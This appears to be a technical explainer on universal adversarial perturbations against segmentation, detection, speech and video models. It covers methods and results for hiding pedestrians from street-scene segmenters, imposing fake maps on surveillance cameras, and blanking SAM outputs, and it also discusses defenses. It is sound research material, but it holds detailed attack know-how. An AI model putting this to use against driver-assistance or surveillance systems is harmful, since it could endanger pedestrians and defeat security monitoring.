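# Universal adversarial perturbations against segmentation, detection, audio and video models

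## What a universal perturbation is, and what changes beyond image classification

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's output wrong. Many methods compute the change for one particular input, so the attacker has to repeat the computation for each new one. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed signal that makes a model fail on most inputs it is added to. The attacker does the heavy computation once, in advance, and then only has to add the signal to each input.

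Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such signals exist for image classifiers, the models that give one label to a whole picture. They look for a signal $\delta$ with two properties:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\,\big] \ge r$$

Here $x$ is an image from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images, $k(x)$ is the classifier's label for it, $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the perturbation, and $r$ is the share of images whose label has to change. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure that size. For $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel, and for $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

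Their algorithm goes through a set of sample images. If the current signal doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change to the signal that pushes the image across the classifier's decision boundary, then brings the signal back within the size limit. It repeats these passes until the signal changes the labels of the required share of the sample.

With 10,000 sample images and a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the signals changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. On one of the six, a computed signal changed 85% of the labels, while a random signal of the same size changed 10%. The authors attribute the gap to a strong correlation between the directions in which different images lie closest to a decision boundary, which allows one direction to work for many images. Even a random signal from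 the 100-dimensional subspace that best captures those directions changed nearly 38% of the labels.

The share of changed labels, called the fooling ratio, is measured against the model's original predictions rather than the true labels, so an image counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction. Although the attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong output would do, most of the altered images were assigned to a few "dominant" labels. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong output beforehand.

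A budget of 10 has since become a popular choice, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), which writes it as 10/255 because it scales pixel values from 0 to 1. This is about 4% of the brightest value in an average image. People can often just about see a distortion of that size, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out, which is why the original authors wrote "quasi-imperceptible". Some later budgets are larger, such as the 12/255 used by *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that take several images together with text. For sound, the budget limits the change to any audio sample and can't be compared directly with an image budget. A perturbation that works across many inputs is generally less effective within a given budget than one made for a single input, which can exploit that input's weak points,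 as *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

The fooling ratios above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute gradients through the target model and so knows how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker cannot compute these gradients. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines the black-box setting as one where the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or architecture. Such an attacker may be able to query the model and see its outputs, or may compute the perturbation on a surrogate, which is another available model, and rely on it transferring to the target.

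Universal perturbations transfer between networks, but unevenly. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images, the closely related VGG-16 on 73.5% and the more distant GoogLeNet on 53.6%. The one computed on GoogLeNet fooled it on 78.9% of images, but fooled the other five networks on at most 46.2%. Targeted transfer is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues report low success for it on most networks, with better results within one family of architectures.

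An attacker can also use surrogate data. When Zhang and colleagues computed their perturbations on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, instead of ImageNet, the classifiers' training data, the fooling ratio fell by 2 points on VGG-16 and by 12 on GoogLeNet. Lacking the training data therefore weakens the attack, but not by a great deal, at least for whole-image labels.

### The general objective

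The 2016 definition only fits models that output one label. A more general form covers the other cases:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; c\sim\mathcal C}\Big[\,\mathcal L\big(\,f(a(x,\delta,c),\,c),\; y^{*}(x)\,\big)\Big]$$

The model is $f$, and its output may be a map, a list or a sentence. The inputs $x$ follow the distribution $\mathcal D$. The conditions the attacker does not control are written $c$, such as the prompt a user will type, when speech begins or the room where a loudspeaker stands, and $\mathcal C$ is the range of such conditions that the attacker prepares for. The function $a$ gives the altered input as it reaches the model. For a digital image this is $x+\delta$; for a loudspeaker it is the speech plus a delayed and echoing copy of the perturbation. The desired output is $y^{*}(x)$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ shrinks as the actual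 output approaches it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and conditions. An untargeted attack has no desired output, so the attacker uses the correct or original output instead and maximises the loss.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging over conditions, under the name "expectation over transformation", because altered images were known to often stop fooling the classifier after a slight rotation or a change of light. At every step of the optimisation, the method draws random rotations, shifts, scalings and brightness changes and follows the average gradient. Over 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. Each perturbation was made for one image, so it was not universal in the sense used here, but the same averaging works over inputs and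 conditions together.

Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation has to be larger to withstand a wider range of transformations. For example, resisting rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling at once.

A signal can also score well on average yet never work for one kind of prompt. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, therefore train against the prompts under which the model remains most confident that the object is there, which moves the objective from the average case towards the worst case. Attacks can in principle work on unknown prompts, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys image patterns that keep their effect when the attacker does not know what the user will ask.

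### Outputs with many parts, inputs that run over time

A segmentation model labels every pixel, and the natural loss is the average of the classification losses at all pixels. Attacking such a model is difficult because each output pixel depends on a wide patch of the input, and these patches overlap. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that makes a street-scene model output a map chosen by the attacker. The paper notes that a change that moves one pixel towards its desired label may move another away from its own. A classifier has only one label to change, but here the same perturbation has to produce the desired labels at hundreds of thousands of pixels, so it was not obvious beforehand that a universal solution existed.

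The desired output may also depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that one signal could send different pictures to different chosen classes, so targeted universal attacks on classifiers usually use a single target class. But an attacker who wants to hide pedestrians from a segmentation model without changing the rest of its output needs a different target map for each image. The attacker can work out these maps for the images used to compute the signal, but the signal must also produce the right output for later images, for which the attacker has no precomputed map.

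An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and the length of the list varies with the scene. Because no fixed position in the output corresponds to a particular object, such as a pedestrian, the attacker has to choose which candidate boxes the loss should act on. The attacker also has to choose whether to lower confidences to make objects vanish, raise them to create objects that are not there, or swap classes.

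A speech recogniser's transcript has no fixed length either, and the recogniser works out which stretch of sound belongs to which word. To spoil the transcript, an attacker only has to make the words come out wrong. Forcing one chosen sentence onto recordings of different lengths and speeds is a far narrower goal. In speaker verification, the model instead turns a voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of other recordings by the same person. A separate step compares this embedding with the stored voice of the claimed speaker and accepts if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The attacker therefore tries to move embeddings into a region near one stored voice or far from it, and that voice may belong to someone who enrolled long after the model was trained.

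An image perturbation has the same size as the image, but a recording may last two seconds or two minutes, so an audio perturbation of fixed length has to repeat, play before the speech, or cover only part of it. The attacker also may not know when the speech starts. A perturbation that works only when aligned with the start of the utterance fails if it plays a fraction of a second late, so $c$ has to include the unknown offset along with the other conditions. In video, a tracker that carries information over from earlier frames doesn't rely only on the current, altered frame, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which this memory weakened attacks.

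### How to count success

The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average over all classes. Suppose a perfectly segmented image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label every pixel as road. The IoU is then 90/100 = 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so mIoU drops from 1 to 0.45, although 90% of the pixels are still correct. Because all classes have equal weight, small and rare objects can have a large effect on the score (*ELKPPNet*, 2019). For models without a fixed list of classes, the average is taken over objects instead.

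Average precision (AP) is the usual score for detectors. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compute it. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true object by more than a threshold, often 0.5, and each object can match at most one box. One then sorts all boxes by confidence and goes down the list, noting precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of objects found so far). AP is the area under the resulting curve, after smoothing it so that precision never rises as recall increases. The COCO benchmark averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

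Suppose a detector finds all four pedestrians and adds no false boxes, so AP is 1. An attack that hides two of them lowers AP to 0.5. So does an attack that hides nobody but adds four false boxes, all with higher confidence than the true ones. If the false boxes all have lower confidence than the true ones, AP stays at 1. These three situations are very different for an emergency brake.

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. If "turn the light off" is transcribed as "turn the light on", the rate is only 1/4 = 0.25, though the command now means the opposite. If "call home" is transcribed as "we are all at home now", one substitution and four insertions give a rate of 5/2 = 2.5. An empty transcript always scores 1, so a rate above 1 means the recogniser produced extra words.

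In speaker verification, the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that the system accepts. If 10 of 1,000 such attempts succeed without a perturbation and 900 succeed with one, the rate has risen from 1% to 90%. Each rate holds for only one acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users.

The same 90% can therefore stand for quite different outcomes:

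| Reported figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio of 90% | Nine images in ten get a new label | Whether the new label is one the attacker wanted |
| 90% of pixels match the attacker's map | Agreement averaged over all pixels | Whether the remaining tenth contains the one object that matters |
| mIoU falls by 90%, say from 0.70 to 0.07 | Lost overlap with the correct regions | What the model outputs in their place |
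| AP falls by 90% | Missed objects, false boxes and misplaced confidence together | Which of these happened |
| Word error rate of 0.9 | Nine word errors for every ten reference words | Whether any command changed its meaning |
| False acceptance rate of 90% | Nine impostor attempts in ten get through | What happens at a stricter threshold |

For free-text answers, *LAMP* reports the percentage of altered inputs that lead to incorrect outputs, which is hard to judge without the model's error rate on unaltered inputs.

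### What the attacker controls

An attacker with access to the digital file can set every pixel or audio sample exactly. Metzen and colleagues assume this access and note that their method does not directly give a physical attack, because it needs precise control over the digital image. A weaker attacker can only change the signal on its way into the sensor, for instance by putting a film on the camera lens. The film adds the same pattern to every frame, which suits a universal perturbation, but the optics blur its fine detail.

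The perturbation can also be an object in the scene, such as a printed sheet, a sticker or a painted surface. The attacker controls its appearance but not the distance, angle or light, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) stresses that a successful object has to work as all of these vary. Athalye and colleagues also had to account for camera noise and their 3D printer's colour errors. In simulation, the classifier gave their textured objects the chosen label in 83.4% of views. They then printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59%. Two objects are a small sample, but the baseball's lower rate shows how much success can depend on the individual object.

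In an "over the air" attack, the attacker plays the perturbation through a loudspeaker and a microphone picks it up. The attacker can only add to the sound already in the room. On its way to the microphone, the perturbation picks up echoes, which a filter called the room impulse response describes, and it arrives at an unknown moment relative to the speech. Simulating the room while computing the perturbation helps considerably, at least against speaker recognition, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

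## Imposing a segmentation map or removing one class

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues computed two kinds of universal perturbation against a segmentation model with a fixed set of classes, such as road, car and person. The first made the model produce nearly the same map, chosen by the attacker, for every street scene. The second made it stop labelling most pedestrians but left most of the remaining map unchanged. The network is long out of date, but the difficulties they met recur in later attacks on segmentation.

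That network was FCN-8s, an early and influential design that segments images using only convolutional layers. Its first half comes from the image classifier VGG-16 and turns the picture into a coarse grid of features. Its second half scales this grid back up to full size and adds finer detail from earlier layers. Metzen and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes, street photographs from 44 cities with pixel labels in 19 classes, after shrinking the images to 1024 by 512 pixels. It reached an mIoU of 64.8% on 500 validation images, which they also didn't use to compute the perturbations.

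Each output pixel depends on a region of the input called its receptive field, and these regions largely overlap, so it wasn't clear beforehand that such perturbations exist. Metzen and colleagues presumed that the overlap leaves fewer workable perturbations than in classification, even when a perturbation doesn't have to work on every image.

### Choosing the target map

The attack minimises a loss averaged over all pixels:

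$$J(f(x),y^*)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal I}\ell\big(f(x)_{ij},\,y^*_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of pixels, $y^*$ is the map the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy at a pixel, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the class $y^*$ assigns there. A lower $J$ means the output is closer to $y^*$.

The simplest choice of $y^*$ is one fixed map for all images. Metzen and colleagues had in mind an attack on a surveillance camera, where the attacker could use the model's output from a quiet moment as the target, so that the system would still show an empty jewellery shop during a burglary. Cityscapes has no images from fixed cameras, so they tested a harder case, in which they tried to make the model output the hand-labelled map of one street in Mönchengladbach for photographs of different places.

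A fixed map does not work against a moving car, where the scene should change from second to second, so the target depends on the image. The attacker runs the model on the unaltered image and keeps its label wherever it did not predict a person. Each person pixel gets the label of the nearest pixel outside the predicted people. Someone standing on a pavement in front of a wall would be labelled partly as pavement and partly as wall. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, later gave each person pixel the class that the model ranked second there instead, because they found grouping pixels with their neighbours too slow.

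An attacker can create both kinds of target from the model's own predictions, and so can use any large set of street photographs without needing labels.

### One signal for all images

The perturbation $\delta$ starts at zero. At every step the attacker computes how the loss responds to each input value, averages this gradient over all $m$ training images, and moves every value of the perturbation by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the average loss:

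$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x J\big(f(x_k+\delta),\,y^*_k\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient, and $\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon$ limits each value to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Metzen and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ on the 0 to 255 scale, 60 steps, and usually $\varepsilon=10$. With these settings, a value can reach its limit in ten steps, which leaves 50 steps in which it can move back.

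Plain cross-entropy has a flaw when many pixels share one perturbation, because it keeps rewarding higher confidence at pixels that already have the wanted label. Raising the wanted class from a probability of 0.75 to 0.95 at such a pixel lowers the loss by about 0.24. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.57 at a pixel where another class leads lowers the loss by the same amount, but also changes the predicted label to the wanted one. Because the receptive fields overlap, the two improvements may require opposite changes to the input. Metzen and colleagues therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the model predicts the wanted class with a confidence above 0.75. If the confidence drops below that level, the pixel counts again.

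The perturbation can also overfit. For a colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels, it has almost 1.6 million adjustable values, while only 1,700 of the Cityscapes training images contain pedestrians, so it can fit the people in those images and fail on others. To limit this, Metzen and colleagues optimised a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. For removing pedestrians, they chose a tile of 512 by 512 pixels, which appears twice side by side and halves the number of free values. The gradient for each value is then averaged over both copies as well as over all images.

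### How much weight to give the pedestrians

Pedestrians usually fill a small part of a street scene, so they contribute little to a loss averaged over all pixels. The attack on pedestrians therefore multiplies the loss at person pixels by a weight $\omega$ and the loss at all other pixels by $1-\omega$.

Suppose that pedestrians fill 1% of the image and that the loss per pixel is the same everywhere. With equal weights, the background contributes 99 times as much to the total loss as the pedestrians. With $\omega=0.9999$, the pedestrians contribute $0.01\times0.9999\approx0.01$ and the background $0.99\times0.0001\approx0.0001$, so the pedestrians contribute about 100 times as much as the background. The table below shows this calculation alongside the measured results on validation images at a budget of 10.

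| Weight $\omega$ | Pedestrians' total against background's, if they fill 1% | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 : 99 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 1 : 11 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 1 : 1 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 10 : 1 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 100 : 1 | 92% | 86% |

Even when the two groups count equally, the perturbation leaves about a sixth of the pedestrian pixels in place. Each further gain damages more of the background than the one before. Raising the weight from equal to 0.9 hides another 29% of the pedestrian pixels and loses 2% of the background, while the last step in the table hides 4% more and loses 3%. A good weight depends on who or what the attacker has to deceive. An automatic brake might react only to people in its path, but someone watching the screen would notice a damaged background.

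### Results on unseen street scenes

| Budget | Pixels matching the fixed map | Pedestrian pixels hidden, training images | Pedestrian pixels hidden, validation images | Background kept, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 40% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 100% | 93% | 87% |

The attack imposed the fixed map almost as well on validation images as on training images, where the match at a budget of 10 was 92.7%. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set of 2,975 images and to using the same target for every image. They needed neither tiling nor class weights here. The 61% match at a budget of 2 is probably less impressive than it looks, because street scenes photographed from a car tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so two of them share labels at many pixels even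 without an attack.

The perturbation for the fixed map looks like a faint drawing of the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, it again produced something very close to the target map. They suggest that the attack exploits a good network's ability to recognise objects such as walls in dim light as well as in bright sun. This ability would also make the network respond strongly to low-contrast structures, so that those in the perturbation outweighed the high-contrast scene in the photograph.

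Removing pedestrians generalised less well. On the training images, the perturbation hid nearly all pedestrian pixels regardless of tile size or number of images, so the failures on new images come mostly from overfitting. Increasing the number of training images from 100 to 1,700 generally hid more pedestrians in the validation set, as did using smaller tiles. But smaller tiles also damaged the background more, even on the training images, which suggests that they have too few free values to both hide pedestrians and preserve the background. A perturbation computed separately for each image did both almost perfectly, whereas the universal one, at a budget of 2, hid less than half of the pedestrian pixels in its training images.

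The attack hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and kept 86% of background pixels unchanged. Like the fooling ratio, both figures are measured against the model's original prediction, so pedestrians the model had already missed don't count. A pixel counts as hidden if it gets any other class, even one that doesn't fit the surroundings. The remaining 8% of pedestrian pixels could be a thin outline around everybody or a few people whom the model still labels in full. In an image where pedestrians fill 1% of the area, the attack would leave about 400 pedestrian pixels visible and change about 73,000 background pixels, nearly 14 times the area of the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy result would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection.

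Chen and colleagues' attack on an FCN-8s network gives some idea of what an attacker gains by adapting to each image. At the same budget, it hid 74.7% of the targeted pixels and preserved 91.4% of the others on Cityscapes. Their loss gives targeted and other pixels equal weight. With equal weights, the universal perturbation hid only 41% of the targeted pixels, and it hid more than Chen and colleagues' attack only with unequal weights. The comparison is rough because they removed riders as well as pedestrians.

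### Damage transfers better than the chosen map

Metzen and colleagues applied their perturbations, without recomputing them, to CamVid, a set of street images from a different city and camera. The attack weakened only moderately. The predicted segmentation matched the fixed map on 78% of the pixels, and the other perturbation hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels while preserving 79.6% of the background.

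The perturbation for the fixed map, computed on FCN-8s, had a different effect on PSPNet, a more accurate segmentation network. It lowered PSPNet's IoU with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, making the output nearly useless. But the output's IoU with the attacker's map was only 9.5%, so the output matched neither map well.

The damage unsurprisingly carries over to other networks more easily than the target map, which is only one of many possible wrong maps. In the surveillance example, an attacker with only FCN-8s as a surrogate could have disabled PSPNet, which an operator would soon notice, but could not have made it show an empty shop. Metzen and colleagues did not report the same test for the perturbation that removes pedestrians.

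*SegTrans* (2025), which deals with input-specific perturbations, describes their transfer between segmentation models as generally poor. It attributes this to the complicated way these models use context and to differences between the features that the surrogate and the target extract. Its method cuts the image into regions, rearranges their content and optimises the perturbation on the resulting variants, so that the perturbation depends less on how one model interprets the whole scene. The collapse of PSPNet is unusually strong by comparison, and it is a result for a single pair of networks.

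### Generators and attacks without data

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same goal by a different route. Instead of adjusting the perturbation's values directly, they trained a neural network, the generator, to produce it. The generator $g$ with weights $\Theta$ receives a pattern of random noise $z$, which they draw once and then keep fixed. They scale its output to fit the budget:

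$$\delta = g_\Theta(z)\cdot\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\|g_\Theta(z)\|_p}\Big)$$

The attacker adds $\delta$ to the training images, runs the attacked model on them, and uses the resulting loss to update the generator's parameters $\Theta$. When the goal is to impose a chosen segmentation map, the loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the model's output and that map. After training, the attacker discards the generator and keeps only $\delta$.

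They attacked FCN-8s on Cityscapes with the same target map as Metzen and colleagues. The output matched the map on 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% of the pixels at budgets of 5, 10 and 20, compared with 80.3%, 91.0% and 96.3% for the direct method. The generator was slightly worse at the smallest budget and about one percentage point better at the other two. The improvement is small, but it shows that the earlier success didn't depend on one algorithm. The generator's perturbation also came to resemble the target map.

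Poursaeed and colleagues also had a generator produce a new perturbation for each image, which raised the match with the target map to 87.0%, 96.3% and 98.2% at budgets of 5, 10 and 20. The universal perturbation scored 7.5 percentage points lower at a budget of 5, but only one point lower at 20. In their untargeted attack, a universal perturbation reduced mIoU to 12.8%, 4.0% and 2.1% at the same budgets, compared with 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4% for perturbations made for each image. A budget of 10 is more than enough for an attacker who has white-box access to this old network and only wants to wreck the output.

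All these attacks need images similar to those the model will process. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, managed without them. Their method, GD-UAP, ignores the output and tries to make the network's internal units respond as strongly as possible to the perturbation alone:

$$\text{Loss}=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(\delta)\|_2,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

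Here $l_i(\delta)$ is the vector of activations at layer $i$ when the perturbation is the only input, and $K$ is the number of layers included. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activations of any one layer improves the loss by the same amount, so a layer with naturally large values can't dominate. These spurious activations are meant to overwhelm the useful ones when a real image is present. Because the objective contains no labels, it works unchanged for classification, segmentation and estimating distances from a photograph.

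The perturbation's values lie between −10 and 10 during this optimisation, whereas a real image's values range from 0 to 255 and produce much stronger activations. Mopuri and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise with the average and range of natural images, and also tried real training images. The next table gives the results for four segmentation networks trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The score is the "generalised fooling rate", which here equals 100% minus the mIoU between the network's maps before and after the attack.

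| Network | Random noise of the same size | No images | Image-like noise | All training images | Training images with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 14.3% | 80.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 9.2% | 49.4% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| DL-VGG | 10.7% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 44.8% | 66.7% |
| DL-RN101 | 8.8% | 37.1% | 35.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The image selection in the last column addresses the same imbalance as Metzen and colleagues' class weight. Background makes up 65.4% of the pixels in the training images, so a perturbation computed on all of them mainly disrupts background features. Mopuri and colleagues selected 2,833 images that were less than half background, which reduced its share to 33.5%. This gave the best result on three of the four networks. On DL-VGG, using all the training images was worse than using none, which doesn't quite fit their claim that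 the fooling rate rises steadily with better information about the data.

Measured against the correct labels, the mIoU of FCN-8s-VGG fell from 65.5% to 39.1% with image-like noise and to 28.1% with the selected images. An earlier input-specific attack had reduced it to 4.0%. Attacking without data therefore does serious damage but leaves much of the map intact, and the method gives the attacker no way to choose the model's output. "Data-free" is also a slight exaggeration, since Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs to decide when to stop the optimisation.

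### Training a network to resist

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) argue in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations are easier to defend against than input-specific ones. An attacker who may choose a new perturbation for every image can always choose the same one each time, so the worst average loss from a universal attack can't exceed that from an input-specific attack. Ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, prepares it for the stronger, input-specific attacker, and this lowers its accuracy on clean images.

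Mummadi and colleagues trained a network against perturbations closer to universal ones by dividing each batch of training images into small groups and computing one shared perturbation per group. They encountered competition between images, similar to the competition between pixels that Metzen and colleagues had found. In an untargeted attack the cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the optimisation tends to produce extremely confident errors on some images and leave the predictions on others correct. They capped the loss once the probability of the correct class fell to 0.2, so that the perturbation would affect more images.

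On Cityscapes, the defended network withstood universal perturbations about five times as large as the undefended one did, and lost no more than 5% in accuracy. Perturbations strong enough to fool it were plainly visible and showed patterns of the target scene. A person looking at the camera image could notice them, but a system without such a check would still output the false map.

### Transformer segmenters

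FCN-8s and PSPNet are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels layer by layer. Many newer segmenters are transformers, in which an operation called attention lets any part of the image influence any other directly. Transformers are also vulnerable to faint perturbations. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) attacked two of them, SegFormer and Mask2Former, on the dataset ADE20K with input-specific perturbations and a budget of only 2. SegFormer's mIoU dropped to 3.8% and Mask2Former's to 0.35%. Mask2Former had seemed slightly more robust than other models in a run with fewer steps, but only because attacking it took longer.

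Most universal attacks on fixed-class transformers from 2025 and 2026 instead use a small, clearly visible patch that replaces part of the image. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) computed one patch for each of six convolutional networks and one for SegFormer. Each patch covered 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. Their loss counts only the pixels that the model still labels correctly, which serves the same purpose as Metzen and colleagues' cut-off at 0.75.

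SegFormer's mIoU was 0.81 with a patch of random noise and 0.45 with a patch made for it. The convolutional network BiSeNetV2 fell slightly more, from 0.68 to 0.30. In the example images, the errors in convolutional networks stayed mostly near the patch, while in SegFormer the class "building" spread over distant sky and trees. SegFormer's patch had almost no effect on the other six networks, and their patches barely affected SegFormer. This contrasts sharply with PSPNet's collapse, though a patch changes much less of the image than a perturbation spread over all of it.

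Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, had more success by training one patch against both SegFormer and the small convolutional network PIDNet-S. They optimised it first on SegFormer alone and then on both networks, with an extra term that favours changes that harm both. They also placed it where SegFormer was least certain, which in Cityscapes meant near poles. The patch lowered mIoU by 7 to 15 percentage points on four convolutional networks not used in training. On PIDNet-L, for instance, mIoU fell from 0.90 to 0.75, while the earlier patch computed on PIDNet-S alone had left it at 0.90.

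Joint training seems to make the patch less effective. SegFormer's score fell by less than 7 points under the joint patch, from 0.74 to 0.68, compared with 36 points under the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made for it alone. The two experiments used different image sizes and patch positions, which may explain part of the difference. Both attacks are untargeted and entirely digital, and Aggarwal and colleagues say that physical tests are still needed. Shekhar and colleagues rescaled and flipped the street images during training but always pasted the patch upright, at full size and in the centre, whereas a printed patch by the road would appear to change in size and angle as a car approached.

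None of these results shows whether a faint universal perturbation could impose a chosen map on SegFormer or Mask2Former as it did on FCN-8s. Recent work on faint universal perturbations has instead targeted models that segment whatever object a user indicates, as in Zhou and colleagues' attack. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which attacks the video model SAM2, states that its method may not transfer directly to traditional segmenters, because SAM2 outputs masks without class labels.

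## Segmentation models that take prompts

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, has no list of classes. The user gives it an image and a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and the model returns a mask that separates that object from the rest of the image. If an image shows a can and a spoon, the correct output depends on which one the user clicks. The attacker doesn't know the image or the click in advance.

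### From a click to a named concept

SAM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, a prompt encoder turns the coordinates of the point or box into vectors, and a small mask decoder combines the two into one number per pixel. A positive number marks the pixel as part of the object, and a negative number marks it as background. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so it produces the same features wherever the user clicks. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) explains that SAM also lacks the representation of meaning it would need to find an object from a text description.

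SAM2 extended this design to video in 2024. The user usually prompts only the first frame, and the model keeps that prompt for the whole video. It also stores features from several earlier frames in a memory bank. For each new frame, an attention module combines the frame's features with the stored ones before the decoder produces the mask. The mask in frame 50 therefore depends on that frame, some earlier frames and the prompt in frame 1.

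*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added prompts that name a concept. Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", the model returns a separate mask for every yellow school bus in the picture. Given a box around one dog as an example, it looks for all dogs. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from a spatial problem to a semantic one, because the user doesn't show the model where to look.

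SAM3 consists of a detector and a tracker that share one image encoder. The detector proposes many candidate objects and estimates how well each fits the prompt. Deciding whether the picture contains a school bus at all requires context from the whole image, while outlining the bus requires local detail, and Carion and colleagues argue that making every candidate do both can be counterproductive. They gave the decision about the whole image to a separate component, the presence token. The final score of candidate $i$ is a product:

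$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the candidate's raw match score, $p$ is the raw presence score for the phrase, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a raw score into a probability. The model keeps candidates whose $s_i$ exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5. All candidates share the factor $\sigma(p)$, so if it falls below the cut-off, the model discards every candidate, however well it matches the phrase.

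In video, the tracker follows the detected objects using a memory like SAM2's. From time to time, the model replaces the tracker's masks with confident masks from the detector, and it suppresses a tracked object if too few recent detections confirm it. An attack that stops the detector from finding objects may therefore also remove objects that the tracker could still have followed.

### Unknown prompts

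*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) attacks the original SAM. The attacker has the public model but not the users' images or prompts, and wants the model to segment nothing. Targeting the mask for one click would leave the masks for other clicks intact, so for each training image *DarkSAM* draws ten random prompts, runs SAM on all of them and merges the resulting masks into one map of everything in the picture that the model treats as an object. The attack targets this merged map.

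The main loss swaps foreground and background. If $m$ is 1 on the merged foreground and 0 elsewhere, and $f(x+\delta)$ is SAM's number for each pixel of the altered image, the attacker minimises, up to constant factors,

$$\big\|m\,\big(f(x+\delta)+\tau\big)\big\|^2+\big\|(1-m)\,\big(f(x+\delta)-\tau\big)\big\|^2$$

with $\tau=1$. The first term pulls the foreground towards −1, so that it becomes background. The second pulls the background towards +1, so that the model takes it for an object, which further disturbs its judgement of the real ones. This loss needs no labels, and it has a definite target at every pixel.

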